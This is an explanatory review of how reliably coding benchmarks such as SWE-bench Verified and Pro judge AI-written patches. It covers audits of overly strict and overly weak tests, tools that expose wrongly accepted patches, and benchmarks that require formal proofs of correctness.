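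A task from sympy, a mathematics library, has tests that are too wide. The original pull request fixed three issues in one function, but the task description covers only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

If all 82 faulty problems are impossible to pass without guessing or remembering the missing details, a system that always did correct work would score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%.

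OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some of the problems in training. GPT-5.2, one of its own models, solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, taken from the Django project, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's public release notes without seeing the benchmark, but either way the information helped it pass the tests.

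OpenAI looked for more direct evidence of memorization by having GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the reference patch and the tests, and tried different ways of getting the other models to reproduce what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced the central change in one reference patch after being shown a short piece of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another patch word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact change to a username rule from only the task's identifier.

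GPT-5 knew the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for such leaks. The examples are convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the solutions, but they don't show how many points this added to any model's score. OpenAI stopped reporting results on Verified and recommended Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases.

### OpenAI's audit of Pro

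Five months later, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in Pro were broken.

An automated filter examined each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times. They could read the project's code and run its tests, which helped them tell a real omission from a detail that a developer could work out from nearby code. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, identifying 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set.

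In the other review, five software engineers examined each flagged task. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Each engineer formed an opinion before reading the automated analysis but could consult it afterwards, so the two reviews were not fully independent. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both figures leave out any faults in those tasks.

OpenAI grouped the faults into four kinds:

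- Overly strict tests require details of one solution that the instructions do not specify.
- Underspecified instructions leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a developer could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested change, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- Misleading instructions point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The engineers and the agent-based review agreed on the kind of fault in 74% of cases. The engineers were more likely to call a task broken, and more likely to find several faults in it. The engineers and agents disagreed most about low-coverage tests, which, unlike the other kinds of fault, make scores too high. The engineers considered low coverage the main fault in 9.4% of all the public tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

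OpenAI has a stake in the results of both audits because customers compare its models by their scores on these benchmarks. If tests reject correct work, its models are better than their scores suggest. The February audit's method also favoured finding that tests reject correct work, because it reviewed tasks that a model often failed, and a review of such tasks will find many false failures but few false passes. But OpenAI had helped create Verified and had recommended Pro, so both audits also counted against its earlier judgement.

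### Tests written for one fix

Both audits found the same underlying problem with SWE-bench's tests. Developers write the tests in a pull request to confirm that their own fix works, often after a long discussion with the maintainers, and have no reason to make them accept every other possible fix. SWE-bench then uses these tests to judge a system that has read only the issue.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes another example from Django. A form field for dates crashed if someone entered an extremely large year, and the issue requested only a fix for the crash. The test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0". Returning what the user had typed would also stop the crash, and would match how the field already treats other invalid dates, but it would fail the test.

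False failures are harder to prove than false passes. One input on which an accepted patch does the wrong thing is enough to prove a false pass. Proving a false failure requires judging that the rejected patch satisfies the issue, and reasonable people may disagree about what an informally written issue requires.

Aggarwal and Hu of Purdue University tried to detect overly strict tests without human reviewers. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models answered no. On a set of tasks with known answers, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those without. It flagged 23% of the 500 tasks in Verified and 35% of the 731 in Pro. The 30 best systems on Verified resolved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and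 88% of the others.

These figures give OpenAI's audits some outside support, but they are not entirely independent of the audits, because many of the known answers came from OpenAI's 2024 annotations and one of the two judges is an OpenAI model. The method may also be less accurate on Pro, because the known cases were unusually clear and none of those without strict tests came from Pro.

To test the flags on Verified, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of the flagged tasks. The loosened tests still had to reject the unfixed code and accept the reference patch. They then rescored 2,186 patches that had failed only fail-to-pass tests, and 61% now passed. If all the newly passing patches were correct, each of the 30 systems would gain between 33 and 60 tasks out of 500, and 28 systems would change rank.

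Some of the patches were probably wrong, however, because loosening any test lets more patches pass. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of those tasks the inspected patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had rightly covered. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of false failures among these patches.

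A stricter method is to write a different correct fix and run the tests on it. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applied this method to SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training agents. Two AI systems wrote alternative fixes, ran the tests and reviewed each other's disputed cases. At least one system concluded that the tests wrongly rejected a fix in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, and both agreed on 963. The test runs prove that the fixes were rejected, but the AI systems judged whether those fixes were correct.

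Adding tests to catch wrong changes can make this problem worse. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that when SWE-ABS was used to strengthen the tests in Verified, its new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were tied to particular behaviour of the reference patch. Its developers found those tests and revised or removed them before their main evaluation.

### Repairing the tasks

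An evaluator can repair an overly strict task by loosening the tests or by adding the missing requirement to the description. Loosened tests may accept incorrect code. In one of Aggarwal and Hu's repairs, a test that should check for a file path in pylint accepted any absolute path containing the word "pylint". Adding requirements avoids this problem, but it can reveal the solution, and it removes some decisions a developer would normally make.

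In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) mostly added requirements. Their revision of the public set, released in October 2026 by Scale AI and Reflection AI, never changes a hidden test to fit the instructions. They usually discarded tasks with faulty tests. When the instructions were at fault, they added the missing behaviour without describing how the reference patch achieves it. When one of their engineers corrected a task, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference patch wrote a solution from the new instructions. They kept the correction only if this solution passed the hidden tests.

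One corrected task requires a program that finds the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the program has to use the name of its folder. Agents returned "Sample.app", as the instructions implied, but the test expected "Sample". No system had solved the task before the correction. Once the instructions were changed to require removing ".app", all five systems that the paper compares on this task solved it.

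Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89, or 66% in total. In 223 cases, they changed only the files that control grading, for instance so that the scorer would run just the relevant tests instead of the project's whole test suite, so not all of the 66% were broken in OpenAI's sense. Unstated requirements, contradictions and insufficient tests were the main faults in 190 tasks, or 26%, which is much closer to OpenAI's estimate.

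Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 tasks in V2, and the weakest of 11 systems scored 87.2%. These scores suggest that flaws in the tasks caused many of the earlier failures, but the systems were also newer, and Dan and colleagues could not rule out that the systems had memorised some of the fixes. The top systems' scores on the full set are now too close to rank them. On a harder subset of 51 tasks, scores ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%, which separates the weaker systems but not the top four.

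### What laboratories report at the end of 2026

Laboratories no longer agree on one repository benchmark. In August 2026, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) still reported the Intern-S2 model's results on Pro and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which it describes as 300 hand-selected tasks in nine programming languages. Pro's lists of requirements and function names are meant to prevent false failures, but the July audit shows that these lists were often incomplete.

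Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, include a newer coding benchmark, FrontierSWE v2. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 62.3%, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). These figures come from Anthropic, not from an independent test.

OpenAI has called for benchmarks that experienced developers write from scratch. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), released in November, engineers from the freelance network Toptal designed, built and checked every task. An engineer who writes the description and the tests together can make them match, which nobody did for an ordinary pull request. New tasks are also less likely to be in a model's training data. But tasks written from scratch can still be unclear, as the vague descriptions in MBPP showed. The blind check in Pro V2 is a more direct safeguard, because it shows that a person can pass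 the tests using only the instructions.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard should be published without a record of its audits. This record would list the hidden requirements that tests assume and include a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. SWE-bench Pro now has several such subsets. V2 has 642 tasks, while *One to More, More to One* (2026) uses 618 of the original 731, leaving out 113 that audits had found faulty. Scores on "SWE-bench Pro" are therefore hard to compare unless each is published with a statement of which tasks were used.

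## Wrong changes that pass the tests

OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench mostly found tests that reject correct patches. The tests also accept wrong patches, which is easier to miss because few people recheck a task that counts as resolved. Researchers have searched for these false passes by running new tests on patches that passed the benchmark's own tests.

Like EvalPlus, they mostly compare the submitted code with a reference solution. This is less conclusive for a large program than for a single function, because two correct patches may behave differently where the issue doesn't specify what the code should do, and someone still has to decide whether a difference is an error.

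### Comparing a patch with the reference

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 accepted patches that three agents had submitted for SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so it can miss damage elsewhere in the program. Wang and colleagues first ran all of each project's existing test files, and 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passed. One of these patches changed how Django encodes session data, apparently so that Django's existing decoding function could not read it. Counting the 68 as failures lowers the agents' scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

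They then built PatchDiff to find errors that no existing test covers. It uses differential testing, which means running two versions of a program on the same input and comparing the results:

1. Run the project's tests and record which functions lead to the changed code. Choose up to ten functions that the tests call directly, starting with those closest to the change.
2. Give a language model, GPT-4o mini, both patches and the surrounding code. Ask it for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. If a test fails with both, ask the model to repair it.
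3. Run each test 20 times with each patch. Keep it only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

In the task sympy-22714, PatchDiff exposed a wrong change that had passed the tests. Users of sympy can turn off a setting called `evaluate` to stop the library from simplifying expressions. One user reported that with the setting off, creating the point (1, 2) produced the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". The function that extracts a coordinate's imaginary part was returning something that Python treats as true, whatever the coordinate was. The reference patch checks whether the imaginary part is really zero. The patch from an agent called CodeStory instead skips the check whenever the setting is off. With that patch, the point (1, 2) worked and the tests passed, but sympy also accepted points with imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff produced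 a test that tries to create such a point, and only the reference patch raises the error.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). The developers' full set of tests had missed 215 of these. The first author then judged a sample of 77, discussing unclear cases with a colleague. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Half of the 22 had broken something that worked before, as in the sympy example, and six had fixed only part of the problem.

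One undecided case was a patch for the plotting library matplotlib. Saving a certain kind of figure crashed because its canvas could not be stored. The agent's patch leaves the canvas empty when the figure is reloaded, while the reference patch keeps it accessible. The issue does not specify which behavior is right.

If 22 in 77 is typical, about 74 of the 260 patches are wrong. PatchDiff did not flag another 23 patches that failed the developers' tests, which brings the estimated total to 97, or about 11% of all accepted patches. Wang and colleagues calculate that these errors inflate scores by 6.4 points on average, although their abstract gives 6.2. Their margin of error for the sample would put the share of wrong patches between roughly 8% and 14%. The undecided patches are a larger source of uncertainty, because the estimate treats them as correct. If they were all wrong, the share would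 be about 31%. The estimate also leaves out any errors that neither PatchDiff nor the existing tests exposed.

### Extra tests and misread logs

PatchDiff writes tests for one submitted patch at a time. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead generated extra tests for each task, which they could run on every agent's patch. They gave GPT-4o the issue, the original tests and the project's code. The model chose a file, then a function, then the lines where the new tests should go, and wrote many versions of the tests. When an accepted patch and the reference patch gave different results on the new tests, two of the researchers reviewed the tests and patches to decide whether the original tests were insufficient.

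One such task comes from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The fix must let a curve-fitting function handle missing values in either of two lists, x and y. The original test uses data with values missing from both. The patch from IBM's agent removes missing values from each list separately, then raises an error if the lists have different lengths. It passed the original test but failed a new one in which only x had missing values.

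UTBoost found 36 tasks with insufficient tests. Of these, 23 are in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task version of the benchmark, and 26 are in Verified, with some in both. The new tests showed that 170 of 599 accepted patches (28.4%) were wrong on the Lite tasks, and 92 of 584 (15.7%) were wrong on the Verified tasks.

These percentages cover only tasks whose tests had already turned out to be too weak, so they are not error rates for the whole benchmark. The scores of the 44 agents on the Lite leaderboard add up to about 3,450 accepted patches, and 170 wrong ones would be about 5% of that total.

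Some of the paper's 345 wrongly accepted patches passed because of faults in how SWE-bench records test results, rather than weak tests. SWE-bench's software reads each test's result from a text log. When a test's entry ran over two lines, the software sometimes recorded a comment as the test's name, such as "Regression for #9362" in one Django task. Yu and colleagues corrected this and similar faults, which changed the recorded tests for more than half of the tasks in both versions. The correction alone exposed 64 wrongly accepted patches in Lite and 79 in Verified.

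The corrected software and the new tests found 345 wrong patches, 176 in Lite and 169 in Verified, although some tasks appear in both versions. Rescoring changed 18 of the 44 positions on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of the 45 on Verified. Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of an agent called devlo with 54.2%, but after rescoring they tied at 53.6%.

UTBoost can find a weak test only if some agent has submitted a wrong patch that passes it. It misses the weak test if every agent handles the untested case correctly, or if no agent has resolved the task.

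### Writing wrong patches on purpose

Researchers can get around this by writing the wrong patches themselves. Boxi Yu, the lead author of UTBoost, did so with another group of colleagues in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which has two stages.

In the first stage, GPT-5 receives the issue, the reference patch and the original tests, and writes more tests. The software then uses program slicing to find code connected to the change. If a patch alters how a variable is calculated, the slice includes the lines that supply values to the calculation and the lines that use its result. The search stays within the same function or class, so it can miss effects elsewhere. Another tool finds lines in the slice that the tests have not run, and GPT-5 writes tests for them.

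A test can run a line without checking that its result is right, so in the second stage GPT-5 writes mutants, here meaning deliberately wrong patches that pass the original tests. In one task, the astronomy library astropy had to recognise the word "NO" in a data file in any mixture of capital and small letters. A mutant recognised "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passed because the original tests used only the first two. GPT-5 then has to write a test that the mutant fails and the reference patch passes.

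Mutants contributed much more than slicing. GPT-5's first set of tests rejected at least one accepted patch on 190 of the 500 tasks in Verified. Adding tests for the untested lines raised this to 198, and adding tests against mutants raised it to 251.

The 30 best agents on Verified at the end of 2025 had 11,041 accepted patches between them. The SWE-ABS tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), which lowered the average score by 14.6 points. The leading agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth.

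All 30 agents changed rank, but their original scores were all between 70.4% and 78.8%, so small changes were enough to reorder them. When Yu and colleagues applied the UTBoost tests to the same patches, 24 agents changed rank although the average score fell by only 0.7 points. The larger moves are more informative. OpenHands with GPT-5 rose from 20th to 11th, and an earlier version of TRAE fell from 7th to 18th.

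The team also tried SWE-ABS on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, with patches from 13 agents. It rejected at least one previously accepted patch on 97 of the tasks (64.7%), and scores on the sample fell by an average of 16.5 points. This supports the paper's conclusion that harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. The corresponding share for Verified was 50.2%, but the difference doesn't show that Pro's tests are worse. The Pro sample contained only tasks that at least one agent had solved, while the Verified figure includes unsolved tasks, which had no accepted patches to reject.

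Two of the authors sorted 100 of the rejected patches from Verified by kind of error. The preprint and the team's later slides for ICML, a machine-learning conference, give different results:

| Kind of error | Preprint | Slides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 47% | 46% | Django shows a button only to users who may both add and change records, when permission to add should be enough |
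| Incomplete fix | 35% | 29% | sympy handles a user's own kind of permutation correctly in some functions but not in others |
| Wrong type of data | 7% | 13% | Django does not convert a numerical password to text |
| Unusual or boundary case | 7% | 12% | Sphinx prints `A[()]` as `A[]`, which is not valid Python |
| Other | 4% | none | |

In both versions, at least three-quarters of the errors are faulty logic or incomplete fixes. The smaller categories are less certain. The slides give the agreement between the two people as 0.67, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

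### When the added tests are too strict

It is debatable whether failing to handle a numerical password is an error. As Yu and colleagues summarise the issue, Django must pass the database password to another program in a new way. Twenty-five accepted patches did this for passwords stored as text but not for passwords stored as numbers. The reference patch handles both, but the summary does not mention numbers. Whether the 25 patches count as false passes depends on whether one thinks Django should accept a numerical password.

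SWE-ABS is especially prone to tests that are too strict, because GPT-5 is given the reference patch when it writes them. One task was to stop pytest, a testing tool, from crashing when it displayed a certain kind of value. The reference patch happened to shorten the displayed value to 42 characters, and a generated test rejected anything longer.

SWE-ABS has several safeguards against this. GPT-5 reviews its own tests and rewrites any that depend on exact wording or other details of the reference patch. In the astropy task about a misleading error message, for example, it replaced a test for the full message with one for the important words. SWE-ABS also uses a majority vote of three language-model judgements to identify mutants that are equivalent to the reference patch, and loosens any test that rejects one.

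This check on equivalent mutants is probably weak. GPT-5 is told to write a wrong patch, so it produces an equivalent one only by mistake. In the paper's example, the mutant differs from the reference patch only by a missing comment. A mutant that similar cannot reveal a test that would reject a correct fix that is written very differently.

The authors' inspection of all 500 tasks was a better safeguard. They found the 53 tasks with tests tied to the reference patch, and the 19.8% already reflects their corrections. Leaving out those tasks altogether reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2% of the original total. The paper calls 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that this is a share of tasks, not of correct patches. The analysis of 100 rejected patches doesn't show how many correct patches were rejected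 either, because it sorted them by kind of error and had no category for correct ones.

UTBoost and PatchDiff depend more directly on human judgement. UTBoost's reviewers examined the differences its tests exposed, which was manageable because there were so few. PatchDiff's reviewers left two-thirds of the cases in their sample undecided.

Older research on automatic repair suggests that this caution is reasonable. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes a study in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five judgements for each. All five agreed on only 118 patches. In another study it describes, generated tests showed that 16 patches earlier researchers had labelled correct behaved differently from the reference. On closer inspection, ten of those labels were wrong and the other six differences were false alarms.

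Checking new tests against other patches can reduce false alarms. For its stronger version of SWE-Gym, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* kept a new test only if the reference patch passed it, as did every patch that the study had not labelled a false pass. Mistaken labels can still make this check unreliable. When two authors examined 15 supposed false passes without knowing the verdicts, one confirmed 10 and the other 12.

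*SWEPatchTest* (2026) turns the same idea into a benchmark for generated tests. On each of its 619 tasks, the tests must fail on the old code, pass with the reference patch, accept every sampled correct patch and reject every sampled wrong one. The best set-up met all four conditions on only 9.2% of the tasks, although its tests distinguished the old code from the reference patch on 59.3%. But the benchmark uses the official tests to decide which patches are correct, so some of the generated tests' apparent mistakes may be errors in the official tests.

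### Why the estimates differ

The published estimates of the false-pass rate range from 1% to about 20%:

| Method | Accepted patches | Share wrong | What counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developer tests | 877 from 3 agents, Verified | 7.8% | fails an existing test that the reference patch passes |
| PatchDiff and all developer tests | the same 877 | about 11% | certainly wrong, projected from a sample |
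| UTBoost, 2025 | about 3,450 from 44 agents, Lite | about 5% | fails a reviewed new test or a test that the software had misread |
| UTBoost tests, applied in 2026 | 11,041 from 30 agents, Verified | 1.0% | fails a new test |
| SWE-ABS | the same 11,041 | 19.8% | fails a new test, after corrections |

According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), reviewers in an earlier study read 251 patches one by one and found that 12.75% were wrong but had passed the tests. The patches were written by SWE-agent, an agent running GPT-4, for the original SWE-bench, before OpenAI's filtering.

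The gap between 1.0% and 19.8% comes from SWE-ABS's far more demanding tests. Differences between samples cannot explain it, because UTBoost and SWE-ABS were tested on the same patches. Some of the SWE-ABS tests find real errors that UTBoost missed, while others may require specific choices that the issue left open.

Differences between agents probably don't explain why SWE-ABS's figure is higher than PatchDiff's either. PatchDiff's three agents were older and resolved 53% to 62% of tasks, compared with at least 70% for those in the main SWE-ABS evaluation. But in separate results for agents that work only through a command line, SWE-ABS often rejected a larger share of accepted patches from weaker models. It rejected 28% of GPT-4o's and 22% of Claude 4.5 Opus's. On this evidence, PatchDiff's agents should have had at least as large a share of false passes.

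The definition of an error matters more. If Wang and colleagues had counted every difference from the reference patch as an error, their estimate would have been about 32% instead of 11%. The SWE-ABS estimate falls between these figures. SWE-ABS removes the tests it identified as too strict, but it has no undecided category, so a patch that Wang and colleagues might have left undecided counts as wrong if it fails a test.

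The 7.8% is the most reliable of these figures because it comes from tests written by the projects' own developers. The true rate on Verified is probably higher, since those tests missed half of the patches that PatchDiff's reviewers judged certainly wrong. The rate could be one in five, but that figure depends on SWE-ABS being right about what each issue requires.

False passes seem to be rarer where the specification is exact. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined corrected programs for short competition problems that passed the tests but differed from the reference solution. The official judge at LeetCode, a programming exercise site, rejected 4 of 216 (1.85%). The paper also cites another study that found a rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101. Competition organisers write tests to catch wrong solutions, and their problems normally define the required output exactly.

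Adding tests to accepted patches can only lower a score, and loosening tests for rejected patches can only raise it. SWE-ABS lowers the scores of its 30 agents by an average of 73 tasks out of 500. The loosened tests of Aggarwal and Hu would raise scores by 33 to 60 tasks. Both corrections are probably too large, and the agents may differ, but the two kinds of error partly cancel out. An agent's total score on Verified may therefore be more accurate than the verdicts on its individual patches.

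## Proof against a formal specification

SWE-ABS and similar tools exposed wrong patches by adding tests, and further tests might have exposed more. A proof can show that a program meets its specification on every permitted input, including untested ones.

### What a clean test run shows

Suppose a program fails on a fraction ε of inputs, and we test it on n inputs chosen independently at random. The probability that it passes every test is

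(1 − ε)^n.

To find which failure rates a clean run rules out, we set this probability to 5%. When ε is small, (1 − ε)^n is close to e^(−εn), which equals 0.05 when εn is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 300 clean tests, the bound is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 runs of 300 tests would be clean. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean tests.

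The bound applies only to inputs that arise in the same way as the test inputs. If we test the faulty median function on random lists of every length, it will probably fail within the first few tests. If we generate only odd-length lists, the function will pass all 300 tests but still give wrong answers to most users with even-length lists.

Random tests also miss rare failures. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues calculated in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (2026) that a program that fails on one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. Their example is Java's binary search, which had a fault that went unnoticed for nearly a decade because nobody tested it on a large enough array. Security is even harder to test, because attackers look for the inputs that fail, and a failure rate of one in a billion gives little protection if they can work out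 which input causes the failure.

The rule of three gives no bound for HumanEval or SWE-bench, because people choose most benchmark tests deliberately rather than at random. Choosing tests deliberately can be much more efficient, since one well-chosen list exposes the median fault.

### How a proof covers every input

A formal specification usually has a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the output. A proof shows that every input meeting the precondition leads to an output that meets the postcondition.

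Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, give the example of a program that reverses the digits of a whole number. The program tracks the digits still to be moved and the result so far. For 123, these are 123 and 0 at the start, then 12 and 3, then 1 and 32, and finally 0 and 321. At every stage, moving the remaining digits across would produce the right answer. A statement that stays true each time a loop repeats, like this one, is called a loop invariant. The proof shows that the invariant is true at the start and that each step keeps it true, so the result must be right when no digits remain. The same argument works for every starting number, without having to try each one.

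A proof checker is a program that checks a proof that code meets its specification. *AlgoVeri* (2026) compares three of them. Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and Verus, a tool for Rust, use an automatic solver that tries to complete the proof from hints the user adds, such as loop invariants. In Lean, the user directs the proof step by step, and a small program called the kernel checks the result. The solvers save work, but it can be hard to tell why one has failed. Lean shows which step went wrong, which helps an AI system correct its proof.

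Users do not need to trust whoever wrote the proof, because the checker rejects invalid proofs. An AI system can therefore find one by guesswork. But the checker cannot determine whether the specification matches what the user wanted.

### A specification for the median

Here is a specification for the median, in ordinary mathematical notation instead of a checker's exact language:

```
precondition:   numbers is not empty
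postcondition:  there is a list s, of length n, such that
                  s has the same values as numbers, each equally often
                  s is in ascending order
                  if n is odd,   result = s[(n − 1)/2]
                  if n is even,  result = (s[n/2 − 1] + s[n/2]) / 2
```

Nobody can prove that the faulty median function meets this specification, because it returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] instead of 2.5. The precondition excludes empty lists, so a proof would not show that the function raises the right error for them.

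Now suppose that the author writes a simpler postcondition:

```
at least half of the values in numbers are ≤ result, and
at least half of the values in numbers are ≥ result
```

This is a common definition of a median in probability theory, but more than one number can satisfy it. For [1, 2, 3, 4], any number from 2 to 3 does. The faulty function always returns a value that meets both conditions, so it can be proved correct for every non-empty list. A single test that expects 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4] would catch the error, which the proof does not rule out.

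*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A function is supposed to return the largest number in a list, but its postcondition requires only that the result is not negative. Dafny accepts a version that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7].

### The case for requiring proofs

Amrollahi and colleagues, most of whom are at Stanford University, argue that coding benchmarks should require proofs as well as tests. Their main argument is that for any finite set of tests, some program passes them all but gives a wrong answer on another input. They also point out that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. A proof can still settle the question for a particular program. Finally, they argue that because AI companies train models to do well on benchmarks, benchmarks that use only tests give the companies little reason to teach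 models to write proofs.

To show that proofs could work on real software, Amrollahi and colleagues wrote Lean specifications for six bugs from SWE-bench. One was in sympy's function for generating derangements, which are rearrangements that leave no item in its original position. The old code compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself, so it accepted [1, 0] as a derangement of [1, 0]. The specification requires every accepted candidate to differ from the original list in every position. They proved that the corrected code meets this requirement and that the old code does not. They did the same for the other five bugs, with a median of 28 lines of Lean per bug.

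These cases don't show that stronger tests would have missed the bugs. The projects' tests missed them before the fixes, but every SWE-bench task includes at least one test that fails on the old code. Each disproof also depends on a small example, such as [1, 0], that a developer could add as a test. The researchers already knew each bug when they wrote its specification, so the experiment doesn't show that writing specifications would have revealed the bugs.

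The specifications also have gaps. The paper acknowledges that a function that rejected every candidate would satisfy the specification for derangements. And the Lean versions are simplified models of the Python code, so the proofs do not cover everything the real code does.

The claim that stronger tests cannot close the gap is therefore logically correct if closing it means ruling out every error on a very large set of inputs. It is less convincing as a practical claim about SWE-bench, where stronger tests have already exposed many wrong patches. Many of the remaining disputes are about what the issue requires, as with the matplotlib canvas. Whoever writes a specification would have to settle those questions too, and could get them wrong.

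In another experiment, Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write code for the 189 Lean tasks in a benchmark called VERINA, then try to prove the code correct or incorrect. The model's code passed the tests on 142 tasks. Within 50 attempts at each, the model proved 29 of these solutions correct and none incorrect, leaving 113 undecided. The researchers acknowledge that most of the 113 are probably correct. The result shows how hard it was for this model to write proofs, but it is not evidence that the tests missed errors.

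### Benchmarks that require proofs

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can write a specification, code and a proof from an English description. It scores the specification against a reference. A postcondition is sound if it rejects every output that the reference rejects, and complete if it accepts every output that the reference accepts. The simpler median postcondition is complete, but it is not sound because it accepts 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4]. The scorer tries to prove both properties and, if it cannot, checks the specification on examples of right and wrong outputs.

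With one attempt per task, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks, a sound and complete specification for 52.3%, and a valid proof for 4.9%. It completed the whole process on 3.2%. The final proof must use the reference specification, so a model cannot make the proof easier by writing a weak specification.

*VeriContest* (2026) applies a similar design to 1,006 competition problems in Rust, with specifications and proofs in Verus. The best of ten models wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems, but it scored 57.16% on specifications, 13.82% on proofs and 6.76% on the whole process.

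The proof score is already out of date. In October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues at Asymptotic, a company that sells verification, tested their own tool. They translated the code and specifications of 1,007 VeriContest problems into Lean, and agents running Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 of the resulting theorems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The scores are not comparable, because the agents could submit a proof up to 40 times and run Lean freely between submissions, while the models in VeriContest had one attempt. But the tool doesn't explain most of the improvement. When Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 up to ten attempts at the original Verus task, it solved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs.

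Longer programs are harder to write and prove correct. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) contains 43 Lean projects with 2,705 specifications in total. The agent receives the specifications and has 90 minutes to write the code and proofs. GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting met 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. The unfinished projects often needed a shared set of intermediate results that the agent had not found. GPT-5.5 is older than Opus 5.5, so newer agents may do better.

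| Benchmark | Tasks | What the AI system writes | Best result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 functions | specification, code and proof | 3.2% | one attempt, 2025 |
| VeriContest | 1,006 competition problems | specification, code and proof | 6.76% | one attempt, 2026 |
| VeriContest, translated into Lean | 1,007 competition problems | proof only | 100% | agents with repeated checks, October 2026 |
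| Vero | 43 projects | code and proof | 27 of 43 | agents with 90 minutes, August 2026 |

The proof language also affects the results. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write verified code from formal specifications. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, although the problem sets differed.

### Cost, outside systems and wrong specifications

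Specifications take a lot of work to write. Amrollahi and colleagues argue that a benchmark's specifications only have to be written once and can then be used to test every later model. They also note that about half of SWE-bench's tasks come from mathematical libraries, for which Lean already has many of the necessary definitions. But they attempted about twenty bugs to get their six examples, and some of the other attempts relied on assumptions that did not hold for the rest of the project. It is still unknown how much work it would take to write a complete specification for an ordinary SWE-bench task.

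Code that depends on outside systems is harder to prove correct. For example, if the power fails after a program saves a record but before it updates an index, the two will be inconsistent. A proof can cover this only if the specification models power failures. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that programs with many files, stored data or several processes running at once need tools that do not yet exist. Vero leaves out concurrent protocols, in which several processes interact. Even for competition problems, Serbanuta and colleagues had to adapt 27 programs or specifications, for instance by replacing a decimal square root with a whole-number one. Developers still need to test how the program behaves with the real database or network.

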